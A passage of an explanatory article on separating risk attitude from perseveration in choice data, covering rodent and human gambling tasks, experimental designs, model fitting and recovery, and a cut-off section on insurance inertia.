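van Holstein and Floresco (2019), in *Dissociable roles for the ventral and dorsal medial prefrontal cortex*, inactivated different parts of the medial prefrontal cortex during this task. When they inactivated the infralimbic cortex, in the lower part of the region, rats gambled more only when the odds were poor. When they inactivated the prelimbic or anterior cingulate cortex, in the upper part, rats gambled less only when the odds were good. Neither result looks like a general change in risk attitude, and each matches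 half of what stickiness predicts. But van Holstein and Floresco link the upper region's effects to changes in how rats responded to rewards and to negative feedback. Plain stickiness ignores outcomes, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The effect of inactivating the prelimbic cortex therefore depends on the task. Inactivation increases gambling as the odds worsen, but reduces it as they improve or when a sound signals good odds. Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, also seems to play a different role when sounds signal the odds. *Mesocortical dopaminergic regulation of cue-guided risk/reward decision making* (2020), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, reports that blocking one type of dopamine receptor affects choices differently in the Blackjack task than in other risk tasks. A result from one design may not hold in another, even for the same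 brain region.

*Complementary yet Dissociable Influences of Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2025) describes more general shifts in the Blackjack task. Rats gambled less overall when the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes in humans, was inactivated, and more when the lateral part was. Their response to losses and their tendency to make several safe choices in a row also changed, so the shifts in gambling may not reflect risk attitude alone.

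The runs of safe choices don't prove that stickiness changed, because a memoryless rat that made more safe choices would also make more of them in a row.

Signalling the odds requires extra training, because the rats must first learn what the sounds mean. A rat that ignores the sounds will gamble about equally often at good and poor odds, and so will a very sticky rat. Comparing how often a rat gambles after a safe choice and after a gamble, at the same odds, can distinguish the two.

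### Removing the need to reverse an early preference

Some tasks require people to change their minds even though the experimenter never changes the payoffs. The best-known example is the Iowa Gambling Task, which Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a version in which people start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D, but some cards also carry penalties. Drawing ten cards from A or B loses $250 overall, while drawing ten from C or D gains $250.

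People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, tend to keep drawing from decks A and B. Researchers often call these decks risky, but they also lose an average of $25 per card, while the others gain $25. A risk-neutral person should therefore avoid them. Someone who keeps choosing them may like risk, may have failed to learn the payoffs, or may be stuck on an early favourite.

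The order of the cards makes it easy to keep choosing a bad deck. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* explains that in one of the bad decks, the large losses are rare and the first one comes relatively late, so the deck looks good at first. Suppose a deck pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, and the ninth pays $100 but carries a $1,250 penalty. After a person draws all nine in a row, a choice trace with τ = 0.3 has reached 0.96. If the loss had come on the first card, the trace would have been only 0.30, so the late loss has to overcome a much stronger tendency to repeat.

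Slow learning alone would not keep the person on this deck. If the estimate starts at zero and follows the simple learning rule, the ninth card pushes it below zero at any learning rate. A person who still prefers the deck must be repeating earlier choices, learning less from losses than from gains, or choosing for some other reason.

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested whether the patients did poorly because they had to reverse an early preference. They compared healthy people with patients who had ventromedial damage and patients who had damage to the dorsolateral frontal lobe, on the upper outer side of the brain. Both groups of patients did worse than healthy people on the original task. A second version reordered the cards so that the bad decks produced losses early and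 never seemed attractive.

The overall payoffs were the same after the shuffle, so patients with a taste for the risky decks should still have preferred them. But the ventromedial patients now did about as well as healthy people. Fellows and Farah conclude that difficulty in reversing what they had learned largely explains these patients' original results. The dorsolateral patients still did badly, so they must have had a different problem. It may not have been a taste for risk, since trouble remembering what each deck had paid would also have hurt their performance after the shuffle.

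The shuffled version also has a weakness. Early losses can trigger the hot stove effect, so a person who likes risk but reacts strongly to a first bad outcome might also do well.

According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, Bechara and colleagues had changed the task differently, making the punishments immediate and delaying the rewards. Healthy people learned to prefer the good decks, but patients with ventromedial damage again favoured the bad ones. This counts against the idea that the patients are simply drawn to large immediate rewards, but less clearly against perseveration. If the good decks look bad at first because their punishments come early, people again have to reverse an early preference.

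These patients may also have an unusual attitude to risk. *The drift diffusion model as the choice rule* reports some evidence of greater risk taking in patients with damage to this region. The evidence comes from a probability discounting task, which measures how much a reward loses value as it becomes less likely. That task doesn't require people to abandon a deck that first seemed good, so a failure to reverse can't easily explain the result.

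A rat version of the Iowa task avoids the reversal by keeping the odds fixed and testing only after the animals have settled on a preference. Zeeb, Baarendse and colleagues (2015, *Inactivation of the prelimbic or infralimbic cortex impairs decision-making*) trained rats for at least 24 sessions on four options. The best option gave two pellets 80% of the time, with a 10-second wait after a loss. The worst gave four pellets 40% of the time, with a 40-second wait after a loss.

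Inactivating the infralimbic cortex in seven rats impaired their choices, and they seemed to choose the best option less and the worst one more. Inactivating the prelimbic cortex in 11 rats appeared to have a similar effect, but it was not quite significant on its own (p = 0.07). Greater perseveration is an unlikely cause, since it would have kept the rats on the option they usually chose. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex had no significant effect. Zeeb and colleagues note that damage to this region may increase perseveration or disrupt reversal learning, either of which could look like a preference for risk in tasks that require a reversal.

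### Forced choices and full feedback

An experimenter can also make some of the choices for the agent. Suppose the odds are stated, and an agent has a pull of u = 0.5 towards the safe option and a stickiness of φ = 1. It would take the safe option 82% of the time after a forced safe choice and 38% after a forced gamble. Without stickiness, it would take the safe option 62% of the time in both cases.

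These percentages are enough to estimate both quantities. The log-odds of 82% and 38% are about 1.5 and −0.5. The pull towards safety is half their sum, 0.5, and the stickiness is half their difference, 1. When the agent has to learn the odds, each forced gamble also changes its estimate of the gamble, so the experimenter has to account for what the forced gambles paid.

A forced choice may not create the same tendency to repeat as a free one. Suppose an agent freely chooses the safe option eight times and must then gamble four times. If only free choices create the tendency, a perseverating agent will return to the safe option as soon as it can, as a risk-averse agent would. Forced choices can therefore separate perseveration from risk aversion only if they also make the agent more likely to repeat them.

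When subjects have to learn the odds, forced choices also weaken the hot stove effect, as in Arkadir's study. Zeeb and colleagues gave their rats seven forced sessions before letting them choose freely.

*Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* (Paunov, L'Hôtellier et al., 2024) used forced choices to study a related problem, whether people seek or avoid options they know little about. An agent that repeats its choices can seem to avoid uncertainty, because it mostly takes the option it has tried recently and therefore knows best. Leaving an option after a bad outcome can look like seeking uncertainty, because the agent moves to one it knows less well. Free choices make the problem harder because people try good options more often, so the options they know least tend to be the ones they expect to be less rewarding.

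Each block had 96 choices between two options that paid between 1 and 100 points. The average payoff of each option sometimes changed without warning, and people saw only what their chosen option paid. Eight free choices alternated with four forced ones, which weakened the link between how well people knew an option and how much they expected it to pay. Paunov and colleagues then modelled whether each person repeated or switched, based on expected payoff, uncertainty, a general tendency to repeat, and a tendency to stay after wins and leave after losses.

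Both tendencies affected choices in the final sample of 56 people, and people relied on them more when they were more uncertain. Even when the model included these tendencies, some people sought uncertainty and others avoided it. Such differences can cancel out in a group average and make people seem indifferent to uncertainty. *eLife*, which published the work as a reviewed preprint, judged the evidence solid but said that some claims need refinement, including the claim that a person's attitude to uncertainty is stable.

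Uncertainty in this sense is different from risk. A person can learn an option's average payoff by drawing from it more times, but its payoffs remain just as variable. A person could dislike unfamiliar options and still enjoy a gamble whose odds they know well.

Feedback on the unchosen option also keeps an agent informed. As with the last-outcome learner, this removes caution caused by missing information but leaves stickiness and any real risk attitude in place. If people choose the safe option less often when they see both payoffs, incomplete sampling is a likely cause, though regret could have the same effect.

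### New positions, new labels and fresh starts

Randomly swapping the positions of the options in every round prevents an agent that favours one side from seeming to have a risk attitude. This is safer than giving half the agents one fixed arrangement and half the other. If every agent pressed left 80% of the time under fixed arrangements, half of them would choose the safe option 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The group average would be 50%, but each agent would seem to have a strong attitude to risk.

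Zeeb and colleagues gave each rat one of two fixed arrangements of the options and found no significant difference between the arrangements. This suggests that the rats didn't share a preference for particular positions, though individual rats could still have had preferences that cancelled out.

Randomizing positions also affects an agent that repeats the last side it pressed, but it can hide a real preference. Suppose an agent has u = 0.5 and adds a bonus of φ = 2 to the side it pressed last. It chooses the safe option 92% of the time when that option is on the side it last pressed and 18% of the time when it is on the other side. Overall, it chooses the safe option 55% of the time, compared with 62% for an agent without stickiness. The experimenter can correct for this by recording the sides, because the log-odds of a safe choice in the two cases are 2.5 and −1.5, and their average is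 0.5, which equals u.

None of this helps if the agent repeats the option itself, wherever it appears. In that case, the experimenter can replace the options' symbols or names. This has the same effect as the new buttons in the opening example, and it likewise can't distinguish risk aversion from a habit of taking whatever is certain. If the odds have to be learned, even a risk-averse agent may choose at random at first, because it doesn't yet know which new option is safe.

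A break between choices is a weaker test. In the choice-trace model, a trace fades only when the agent makes another choice, so an hour's pause would not affect it. If the trace fades with time, repetition should weaken after the break, while a risk attitude should not. Rats that keep the same preference from one day to the next may have a stable risk attitude or a habit that lasts overnight, so a long break alone can't distinguish the two.

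Fresh starts, with new labels and no default option, provide cleaner evidence, but each start yields only a single choice unaffected by earlier choices. If the agent's true rate of choosing the safe option is 62%, an experimenter would need about 130 starts for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the 5% significance level. If the agent tends to start with whichever option is listed first, the experimenter also has to vary the order of the options.

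### Changing the spread but not the average

A gamble between 4 and 6 points has the same average as one between 0 and 10, but much less risk. A risk-averse agent should be more willing to take it. The spread makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent that tends to repeat its choices, as long as the odds are known.

The table shows the long-run share of safe choices when an agent chooses between a sure 5 and three such gambles in random order. The first two agents have u(x) = √x and β = 2.1.

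| Agent | Gamble 4 or 6 | Gamble 2 or 8 | Gamble 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse, no stickiness | 51% | 56% | 80% |
| Risk averse, φ = 2 | 67% | 69% | 79% |
| Risk neutral, φ = 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If safe choices change with the gamble's spread, that is good evidence of a risk attitude, but stickiness makes the change smaller. Because the sticky risk-averse agent carries over safe choices from the riskier questions, it also seems very cautious about the gamble between 4 and 6, where its true risk premium is only about 0.05 points.

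This design is harder to use when agents learn the odds. A wider spread leads to larger prediction errors, so it strengthens both the hot stove effect and the caution that comes from learning more from bad surprises. An increase in safe choices would then show that the spread matters, but not why. People's response to spread can also depend on whether they have just had a pleasant surprise or a disappointment, as in Moeller's experiment.

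The experimenter must also decide which average to hold constant. In the rat task of Zeeb and colleagues, the best and worst options both average 1.6 pellets per choice (0.8 × 2 and 0.4 × 4). Rats that move from the best option to the worst accept more variable rewards, but their average wait after a choice also rises from 2 seconds to 24, so they earn much less food in a session of fixed length. A preference for the worst option may therefore reflect a taste for risk, indifference to delay or a failure to learn how long the waits are.

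### A control without risk

A riskless control replaces each gamble with a guaranteed payment equal to its average payout. In the running example, both buttons would pay 5 points every time, and the rest of the task would stay the same. Any remaining preference can't be an attitude to risk, because neither button is risky.

The indifferent agent that repeats 95% of its choices would seem to have a preference as often in the control as in the original task. The control therefore shows how much counts vary between people because of repetition alone. If counts vary no more in the original task than in the control, the original counts give little reason to think that people differ in their attitudes to risk.

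The difference between the two versions shows that a risk attitude exists, but repetition can still exaggerate its size. An agent with u = 0.5 and φ = 2 makes 71% safe choices in the original task and 50% in the control, a difference of 21 percentage points. Without stickiness, the difference would be 12 points.

When the odds have to be learned, the control also removes the hot stove effect and the effects of asymmetric learning, because guaranteed payoffs soon stop producing surprises. An agent that is cautious in the original task but not in the control could therefore be risk averse or have learned its caution from bad outcomes. Adding a version with full feedback would help identify the hot stove effect.

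The Blackjack experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex included a control in which sounds signalled which action gave the larger of two certain rewards. *Complementary yet Dissociable Influences of Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex* reports that inactivating either the medial or the lateral part disrupted the rats' choices in this control. The rats could still choose correctly between a rewarded and an unrewarded action, so they had not stopped using sounds altogether. Difficulty using the sounds to find the larger reward may explain some of the change in their gambling. It can't explain all of it, because both inactivations disrupted the control but shifted gambling in opposite directions.

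A riskless control can be awkward to build. An exact riskless version of the Blackjack task would need to give two pellets in good-odds rounds and half a pellet in poor-odds ones, so the experimenter would have to cut pellets in half or scale up all the rewards. People may also lose concentration if they notice that both options give the same reward.

### Choosing between the designs

The designs work best together. When the odds are stated, an experimenter can use several spreads, random positions and some forced choices in a single session, and estimate both risk attitude and stickiness from the same agent. When the agent has to learn the odds, full feedback and a riskless control help identify caution that comes from the learning itself. The table lists the behavior expected in each design from an agent with only a risk attitude and from one that only perseverates.

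| Design | Risk attitude | Perseveration | Cost or open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the odds | Shifts choices the same way in both orders | Delays switching, so the apparent attitude reverses with the order | Slow learning looks the same; trained animals may anticipate the order |
| Signal the odds in every round | Shifts choices the same way at good and poor odds | Makes choices at good and poor odds more alike | Ignoring the signal looks similar; animals need long training |
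| Move losses to the start | Preference for risky decks remains | Early attachment to bad decks disappears | An early loss may also put off someone who likes risk |
| Force some choices | Next free choice is the same after either forced option | Next free choice tends to repeat the forced one | Forced choices may not create a habit; their payoffs also teach |
| Show both payoffs | Preference remains | Repetition remains | Removes the hot stove effect but may add regret |
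| Randomise positions | Preference follows the safe option | Repeating one side produces no preference between options | Can dilute a real preference; misses repetition of the option itself |
| Use new labels or fresh starts | Preference appears in the first round if the odds are stated | First choice shows no preference | Few informative choices; a habit of choosing certainty survives |
| Change the spread, not the average | Preference grows with the spread | Repetition stays the same | With learned odds, learned caution grows too |
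| Pay the average for certain | Preference disappears | Repetition remains | Also removes learned caution; attention may drop |

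## Fitting risk attitude and perseveration in one model

Even a well-designed task only produces a list of choices, and a researcher needs a model to turn that list into a risk attitude. When the odds are stated, the pieces introduced so far fit into one formula for the log-odds of a safe choice:

β(V_safe − V_gamble) + φ(C_safe − C_gamble) + γL

V is what each option is worth to the agent, which for the gamble is its expected utility. C is the choice trace, or just the last choice if τ = 1. L is 1 when the safe option is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, so γ measures position bias. A lapse rate, ε, covers the rounds in which the agent picks at random, perhaps because it isn't paying attention. The probability of a safe choice is then

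ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Each term needs its own kind of variation in the data.

| Term | What identifies it | What it merges with if the options never change |
|---|---|---|
| Utility difference | Several sure amounts and several gambles | β, because only their product affects choices |
| Inverse temperature β | How sharply choices respond to a change in the sure amount | The utility difference |
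| Stickiness φ | The same question after a safe choice and after a gamble | The lapse rate |
| Trace decay τ | Different older choices before the same last choice | Nothing, if φ is not zero and there are enough rounds |
| Position bias γ | The same options on swapped sides | The pull of the safe option |
| Lapse rate ε | Questions with an obvious answer | The pull of the safe option and φ |

A question with an obvious answer might offer a choice between €3.85 for certain and €2. An agent that perseverates gets such questions wrong mostly when the better option differs in type from its last choice, whereas an agent that lapses gets them wrong regardless of what it chose before.

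If the same two options appear in the same places in every round, the first and last terms of the formula never change. Their sum is the constant pull u from earlier sections. No amount of data can then show how much of u comes from β, the utilities or position bias.

### Estimating the pull from two frequencies

In the simplest case, the options are fixed, only the last choice matters and the agent never lapses. Suppose the agent takes the safe option 88% of the time after a safe choice and 38% of the time after a gamble. The corresponding log-odds are 1.99 and −0.49. Half their sum gives u ≈ 0.75, and half their difference gives φ ≈ 1.24.

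In the long run, this agent takes the safe option in 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.12) = 76% of rounds. Someone who ignored the order of the choices would estimate the agent's preference for the safe option as the log-odds of 76%, or 1.15, which is about 50% too high.

These estimates need a fair amount of data. In 100 rounds, about 76 choices follow a safe choice and 24 follow a gamble, which gives both u and φ a standard error of about 0.27. The 95% confidence interval for u is then roughly 0.2 to 1.3. With 20 rounds, the standard error is about 0.6, so the data can't show that the agent prefers the safe option.

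More rounds would not reveal lapses, because a model with lapses can produce the same choice rates with different parameters. If the agent picked at random in 10% of rounds, the same 88% and 38% would imply u ≈ 0.96 and φ ≈ 1.51. A choice trace, in which choices before the most recent one also have an effect, is easier to detect. Under plain stickiness, an agent that has just chosen safe should behave the same way whether it gambled or played safe in the round before that.

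### From a pull to a risk attitude

A pull of u = 0.75 doesn't determine how much the agent dislikes risk. Suppose the safe option gives 5 points, there is no position bias and we measure value in points. The gamble's certainty equivalent is then 5 − u/β. If β = 0.5, it is 3.5 points, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 points to avoid the gamble. If β = 3, it is 4.75 points, so the agent is almost risk neutral but responds sharply to small differences in value.

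Changing the sure amount distinguishes these two agents. If it drops to 4 points, the pull falls to 0.25 for the agent with β = 0.5 and to −2.25 for the one with β = 3. With φ = 1.24, the first agent takes the sure 4 points in 82% of rounds after a safe choice and 27% of rounds after a gamble. The second agent takes them in 27% and 3% of those rounds, respectively.

φ is still necessary when the payoffs vary. At β = 0.5, using the inflated pull of 1.15 would give a certainty equivalent of 2.7 points instead of 3.5. Finding the shape of the utility function also requires several gambles with different spreads, because many curves fit a single certainty equivalent.

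### A model of the Iowa Gambling Task

When people learn the payoffs, the model also has to describe how they learn. In *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation*, Worthy, Pang and Byrne (2013) built such a model, Value-Plus-Perseveration, for the Iowa Gambling Task. They fitted it to the choices of 35 students, who each drew 100 cards from the four decks.

The model first turns the net payoff x of a card into a utility v:

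v = x^s for a gain, and v = −λ|x|^s for a loss

The exponent s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra points lose their effect. The loss-aversion parameter λ sets how heavily losses count, and a value above 1 means that they count more than gains of the same size. The model then keeps two numbers for each deck, an expected value E and a perseveration strength P:

E ← E + α(v − E) for the chosen deck

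P ← kP + d for the chosen deck, and P ← kP for the others

The decay parameter k, between 0 and 1, determines how much of P carries over from one draw to the next. The increment d takes one value after a loss and another after any other outcome. The model combines the expected value E with P as wE + (1 − w)P, where w is the weight on E, and uses a softmax rule to select a deck.

Worthy and colleagues compared this model with models that have no perseveration and with models in which a single number for each deck represents both value and perseveration. In the single-number models, the value of every deck shrinks on every draw, and the chosen deck then gains the utility of its latest card. A deck that usually pays therefore rises in value partly because the person keeps choosing it. The table shows the three models that use the same utility function. AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra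 parameters, and lower is better. Performance is the share of draws from the good decks minus the share from the bad ones.

| Model | AIC | Average λ | Correlation of λ with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value only | 246.6 | 1.12 | 0.31 |
| One number for value and repetition | 233.9 | 2.56 | 0.05 |
| Value-Plus-Perseveration | 211.8 | 1.15 | 0.60 |

The same 35 students seem far more averse to losses when the model uses one number for both value and repetition. In that model, their estimated loss aversion is also almost unrelated to how well they played, but the correlation is strong and significant when perseveration has its own term.

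The students switched decks about 62 times in 100 draws. In simulations, the expected-value models switched more often and the single-number models less often. Value-Plus-Perseveration also averaged about 62 switches.

The evidence for the model is weaker than these results suggest. It has eight parameters, and its advantage shrinks under BIC, which penalizes parameters more heavily. A win-stay lose-shift model with two parameters scores 237.0 on BIC, against 232.6 for Value-Plus-Perseveration. The correlation with performance also isn't an independent test, since λ and the performance score come from the same draws. A better test would be to predict the students' choices in another task. Worthy and colleagues expected the model to pass this test but did not run it.

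The estimates for individual students are less certain still. Many values of λ were at the edge of the allowed range of 0 to 5, which may reflect the fitting method more than the students. Worthy and colleagues therefore refitted the model hierarchically, so each student's estimate also drew on the rest of the group. Extreme values became less common, and the correlation with performance was 0.52.

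It is also doubtful that P measures perseveration in the sense used here, because d depends on the outcome. The average d was 0.01 after a gain and −0.31 after a loss, so for the typical student the term hardly encouraged repetition and mainly pushed them away from a deck that had just lost. λ also makes people leave after a loss, so the model can attribute the same switches to either one. The difference is that the size of a loss doesn't affect P. A net loss of 1,150 points changes P exactly as much as a net loss of 50, but changes E much more. Large losses are rare in 100 draws, so there is little data to separate the two effects.

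Nor is λ the same as a risk attitude, since even a risk-neutral person should avoid the bad decks.

Later work kept a separate term for perseveration. *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence* applied the Value-Plus-Perseveration model to former drug users. *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns* describes the newer Outcome-Representation Learning model, which also includes perseveration and adds a preference for decks that win often.

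### Simulating agents and recovering their parameters

A researcher can look for competition between d and λ before running an experiment, first by simulating agents with known parameters in the planned task. If risk-averse agents and sticky risk-neutral agents make much the same choices, no fitting method will separate them.

The next check is parameter recovery, which means fitting the model to the simulated choices and comparing the estimates with the true values. Parameters often fail this check because one can compensate for another. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) fixes β at 25 for everyone because β trades off with the learning rate. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), a learning rate between 0.1 and 0.3 could be recovered if choices were not too noisy. Above 0.5, the estimates barely changed with the true rate and mostly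 reflected the noise.

Models with both a risk parameter and a perseveration parameter can pass parameter recovery tests, though not always easily. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) fits seven parameters per person, including one for risk sensitivity, one for perseveration and three inverse temperatures. The rank correlation between true and recovered risk sensitivity was 0.71, which required holding constant another parameter that had been hard to estimate. Sugawara and Katahira were concerned that φ might trade off with β in their web experiment, but they found no significant correlation between the two, and their recovery correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.98.

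Parameter estimates can correlate highly with the true values and still be biased. If every estimate of φ were 0.3 too low, the correlation would be perfect. The false learning bias that Vidal-Perez and colleagues found in hybrid models is an error of this kind, so a recovery check should report the average error as well as the correlation.

Even when the fitted model is correct, the choices may not determine its parameters. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated agents that chose among four options with drifting payoffs. The agents weighed what they had learned against a tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice, took the highest-scoring option in 90% of rounds and picked at random otherwise. Xie then fitted the same type of model to 150 choices per agent. Between 85% and 97% of agents, depending on the weight given to reward, had several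 sets of parameters that fitted exactly equally well, because a small change in a parameter often leaves the same option with the highest score. A softmax rule makes exact ties less likely, since its probabilities change smoothly with the parameters.

### Recovering the right model

A researcher may also want to know whether an agent perseverates at all. Model recovery tests whether model comparison can reveal this. The researcher simulates agents from each candidate model, fits all the models to each data set and counts how often the comparison identifies the true one.

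Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, checked whether model comparison could identify which of four models had generated simulated data. The models had one learning rate, two learning rates, one learning rate plus stickiness, or two learning rates plus stickiness (the hybrid model). When the hybrid model generated the data, it was selected only 47% of the time, and the model with one rate plus stickiness was selected 37% of the time. Suzuki and colleagues therefore left the hybrid model out of their main analysis.

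The study included 29 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 17 with problem gambling and 34 healthy people. Participants chose between pictures that differed in their chances of winning a point or, in separate rounds, of losing one. In the rounds with wins, the model with two learning rates (α+ and α−) and no stickiness fitted all three groups best. Compared with healthy people, problem gamblers had a higher α+ and a lower α−, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder had a lower α−. In the rounds with losses, the model with stickiness fitted best, and there was no evidence that its parameters differed between the groups.

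Leaving out the hybrid model is also a problem because the winning model for the rounds with wins has no stickiness parameter, so the patients might just have repeated their choices more.

Other results make this less likely. The group differences remained when Suzuki and colleagues included the hybrid model. In a regression that predicted each choice from the previous choice and its outcome, the effect of the previous choice didn't differ significantly between the groups. Brain scans showed a stronger response to good surprises in problem gamblers and a weaker response to bad ones in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, though the size of each surprise was estimated from the fitted models.

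However, the samples were small, and the study excluded people who chose only one option in more than one of its four main conditions. This rule could have removed the most perseverative participants.

### Comparing predicted and observed switching

Recovery checks assume that one of the candidate models is right. To see whether any of them describes real behaviour, the researcher can compare how often people switch after each kind of outcome with how often each fitted model predicts they will.

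Toyama, Katahira and Kunisato (2023), in *Examinations of Biases by Model Misspecification and Parameter Reliability*, fitted risk attitude and perseveration in one model, using data from 453 people who took the same online task twice, about six weeks apart. In each round, people chose between two pictures of monsters. One picture then won 15 points and one, sometimes the same one, lost 15. The better picture changed from time to time.

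A model with a choice trace outperformed models with plain stickiness, a fixed preference for either picture, or none of these features. That last, simplest model predicted how often people would pick the better picture almost as well as the trace model did. But without perseveration, it predicted that people would stay less often after a win and switch more often after a loss than they really did.

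Leaving out perseveration also distorted the other parameters. In one part of the first session, removing the trace lowered the median learning rate for wins from 0.51 to 0.22 and raised the median β from 4.1 to 6.8. Simulations by Toyama and colleagues suggest that this happens because a low learning rate keeps the estimated values stable, which imitates repetition. It also shrinks the differences between those values, so β has to grow to compensate.

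With stated odds, the error in β can be in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of shuffled questions, stickiness made the agent seem less responsive to payoffs than it was.

A model can predict the next choice well even if its mechanism is wrong. Xie trained neural networks on the choices of simulated agents, including some that relied only on what they had learned from rewards. For those agents, a language model fine-tuned on choices and rewards gave the actual next choice a typical probability of 68%. A version fine-tuned on choices alone gave it 62%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Past choices carry information about past rewards, so a record of choices can look like pure habit even when reward drives every choice.

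Xie also swapped in another agent's rewards to see how the predictions changed. The agents' true choice probabilities depended heavily on these rewards, but the language model's predictions changed much less. A simple learning model predicted worse than the language model but responded to the swap more like the real agents. In a second task, the language model both predicted better and responded more like the real agents.

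### Changing the priors

The last check is to refit the model with different priors. In the studies that Vidal-Perez and colleagues reanalyzed, the prior on φ had a standard deviation of 1, which shrank the estimates. Toyama and colleagues used a standard deviation of 10, which would hardly shrink them. If a group's apparent risk attitude depends on the choice of prior, the data alone don't support it.

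Suzuki and colleagues tried two sets of flatter priors, and their main results didn't change. They also found similar group differences whether they fitted the models hierarchically, to each person separately, or to each group as if everyone in it shared the same parameters. This shows that the results don't depend on how the estimates were combined, but the models could still contain the wrong processes. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates the bias expected from perseveration alone, guards better against that error.

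### How stable the estimates are

Even an accurate estimate of a person's stickiness may be a poor predictor of how they will behave next month. In simulations of the task that Toyama and colleagues used, true and recovered values of φ correlated at 0.93, but estimates from people's two sessions correlated at only about 0.4. If real people varied as much as the simulated ones, estimation error alone would have lowered the correlation between sessions to about 0.86 (0.93²), so φ itself probably changed. On average, both φ and β were higher in the second session, perhaps because people had understood that sticking with a good picture works well.

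The correlations between sessions were 0.51 to 0.56 for β, but only 0.13 to 0.33 for the learning rates. Correlations for questionnaires taken at the same two times were mostly above 0.8. A value of φ from one session is therefore a poor correction for choices made in another, and estimating φ again each time is safer. Toyama and colleagues also excluded people who chose the same picture or the same side more than 90% of the time, so these figures don't cover the most extreme cases.

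### How differences between agents imitate perseveration

Fitting one model to everyone's pooled choices, which is tempting when sessions are short, can make agents appear to perseverate when they don't. Suppose 70% of agents take the safe option 96% of the time, the other 30% take it 30% of the time, and no agent's choice depends on its last one. In the pooled data, a safe choice probably came from a cautious agent, so another safe choice is likely to follow. A gamble probably came from one of the other agents, so another gamble is more likely to follow than it would be after a safe choice.

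Taken together, the agents choose the safe option after 88% of safe choices and 38% of gambles. These are the same frequencies as in the two-frequency example, so fitting the pooled data would again give φ ≈ 1.24, although every agent's true φ is zero. The fit would also give a pull of 0.75, which matches no agent, since the true pulls are about 3.2 and −0.85.

Pooling data across agents can reverse the apparent effect of reward. In one of Xie's simulations, half the agents repeated their last choice 92.5% of the time and the other half only 2.5% of the time. The switchers earned more, so in the pooled data high rewards seemed to make agents switch, though they had no such effect in either group.

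Fitting each agent separately avoids the false stickiness because each agent gets its own risk attitude, but very short records then produce an error in the opposite direction. Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin three times, and we calculate how often heads follows heads for each agent with at least one head in the first two tosses. The average across these agents is 42% rather than 50%, which looks like alternation. The error shrinks as records get longer, and a hierarchical model can help by letting agents differ while using data from the whole group to stabilize the estimates.

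Allowing for differences between agents doesn't help if one agent changes during a session. A single agent that is cautious for 70 rounds and bold for the next 30 would produce almost the same pattern. Shuffling the questions won't prevent this, but forced choices can, because the experimenter then sets the previous choice at random. Researchers can rarely do this with field data, so it is hard to tell switching costs from lasting differences between people.

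### What behaviour alone can't settle

All these checks assume that the model has the right form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. They prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the agent wants.

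Suppose an agent takes the sure 5 in every round. It may be risk-averse and choose well, it may have no preferences and follow a planner that always takes the sure 5, or it may love gambling and have a planner that always picks the option it likes least. Observing the agent in more situations would not show which explanation is right, because the result already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

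Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior may not reveal what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, explanations in which the agent wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what it does, are among the simplest. Reversing both parts of an explanation, so that the agent wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what it wants, adds almost nothing to the program's length. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex, because human biases are so varied.

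The joint model can still be useful, but its conclusions depend on assuming that the agent tends to choose what it values more, that its utilities stay the same from round to round, and that φ doesn't depend on payoffs. Given these assumptions, the frequencies of 88% and 38% determine u and φ. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few modest assumptions may be enough in practice. They point out that people often agree about what others want, which suggests that people already share some such assumptions.

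One of these assumptions is that perseveration, φ, is a tendency separate from what the agent wants. The same formula also describes an agent that enjoys being consistent and values each repetition at φ/β points. The two agents make identical choices in every task described so far, but someone choosing on an agent's behalf would need to know which kind it is, because only the agent that enjoys consistency would want its φ respected.

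## Inertia and risk aversion in economic data

Economists often infer risk attitudes from choices made outside the laboratory, such as which health insurance to buy. Most people make this choice only once a year, and many keep the plan they have. Economists call this inertia, whatever its cause. It can look like risk aversion when people keep the plan with the most coverage.

### True and spurious state dependence

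People who were unemployed last year are more likely than others to be unemployed this year. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), James Heckman distinguished two explanations. Being out of work may itself make it harder to find a job, which is true state dependence, or some people may have lasting characteristics that make them more likely to be unemployed in any year, which is spurious state dependence.

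The same two explanations apply to insurance. Suppose the people of two towns choose every year between full insurance and a cheaper plan that leaves them with more risk. In town A, half the people take full insurance with 90% probability each year and the other half with 10% probability, regardless of their previous choices. In town B, everyone is indifferent between the plans. Each person tosses a coin in the first year and then repeats the previous year's choice with 82% probability.

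| | Town A: lasting differences | Town B: repetition |
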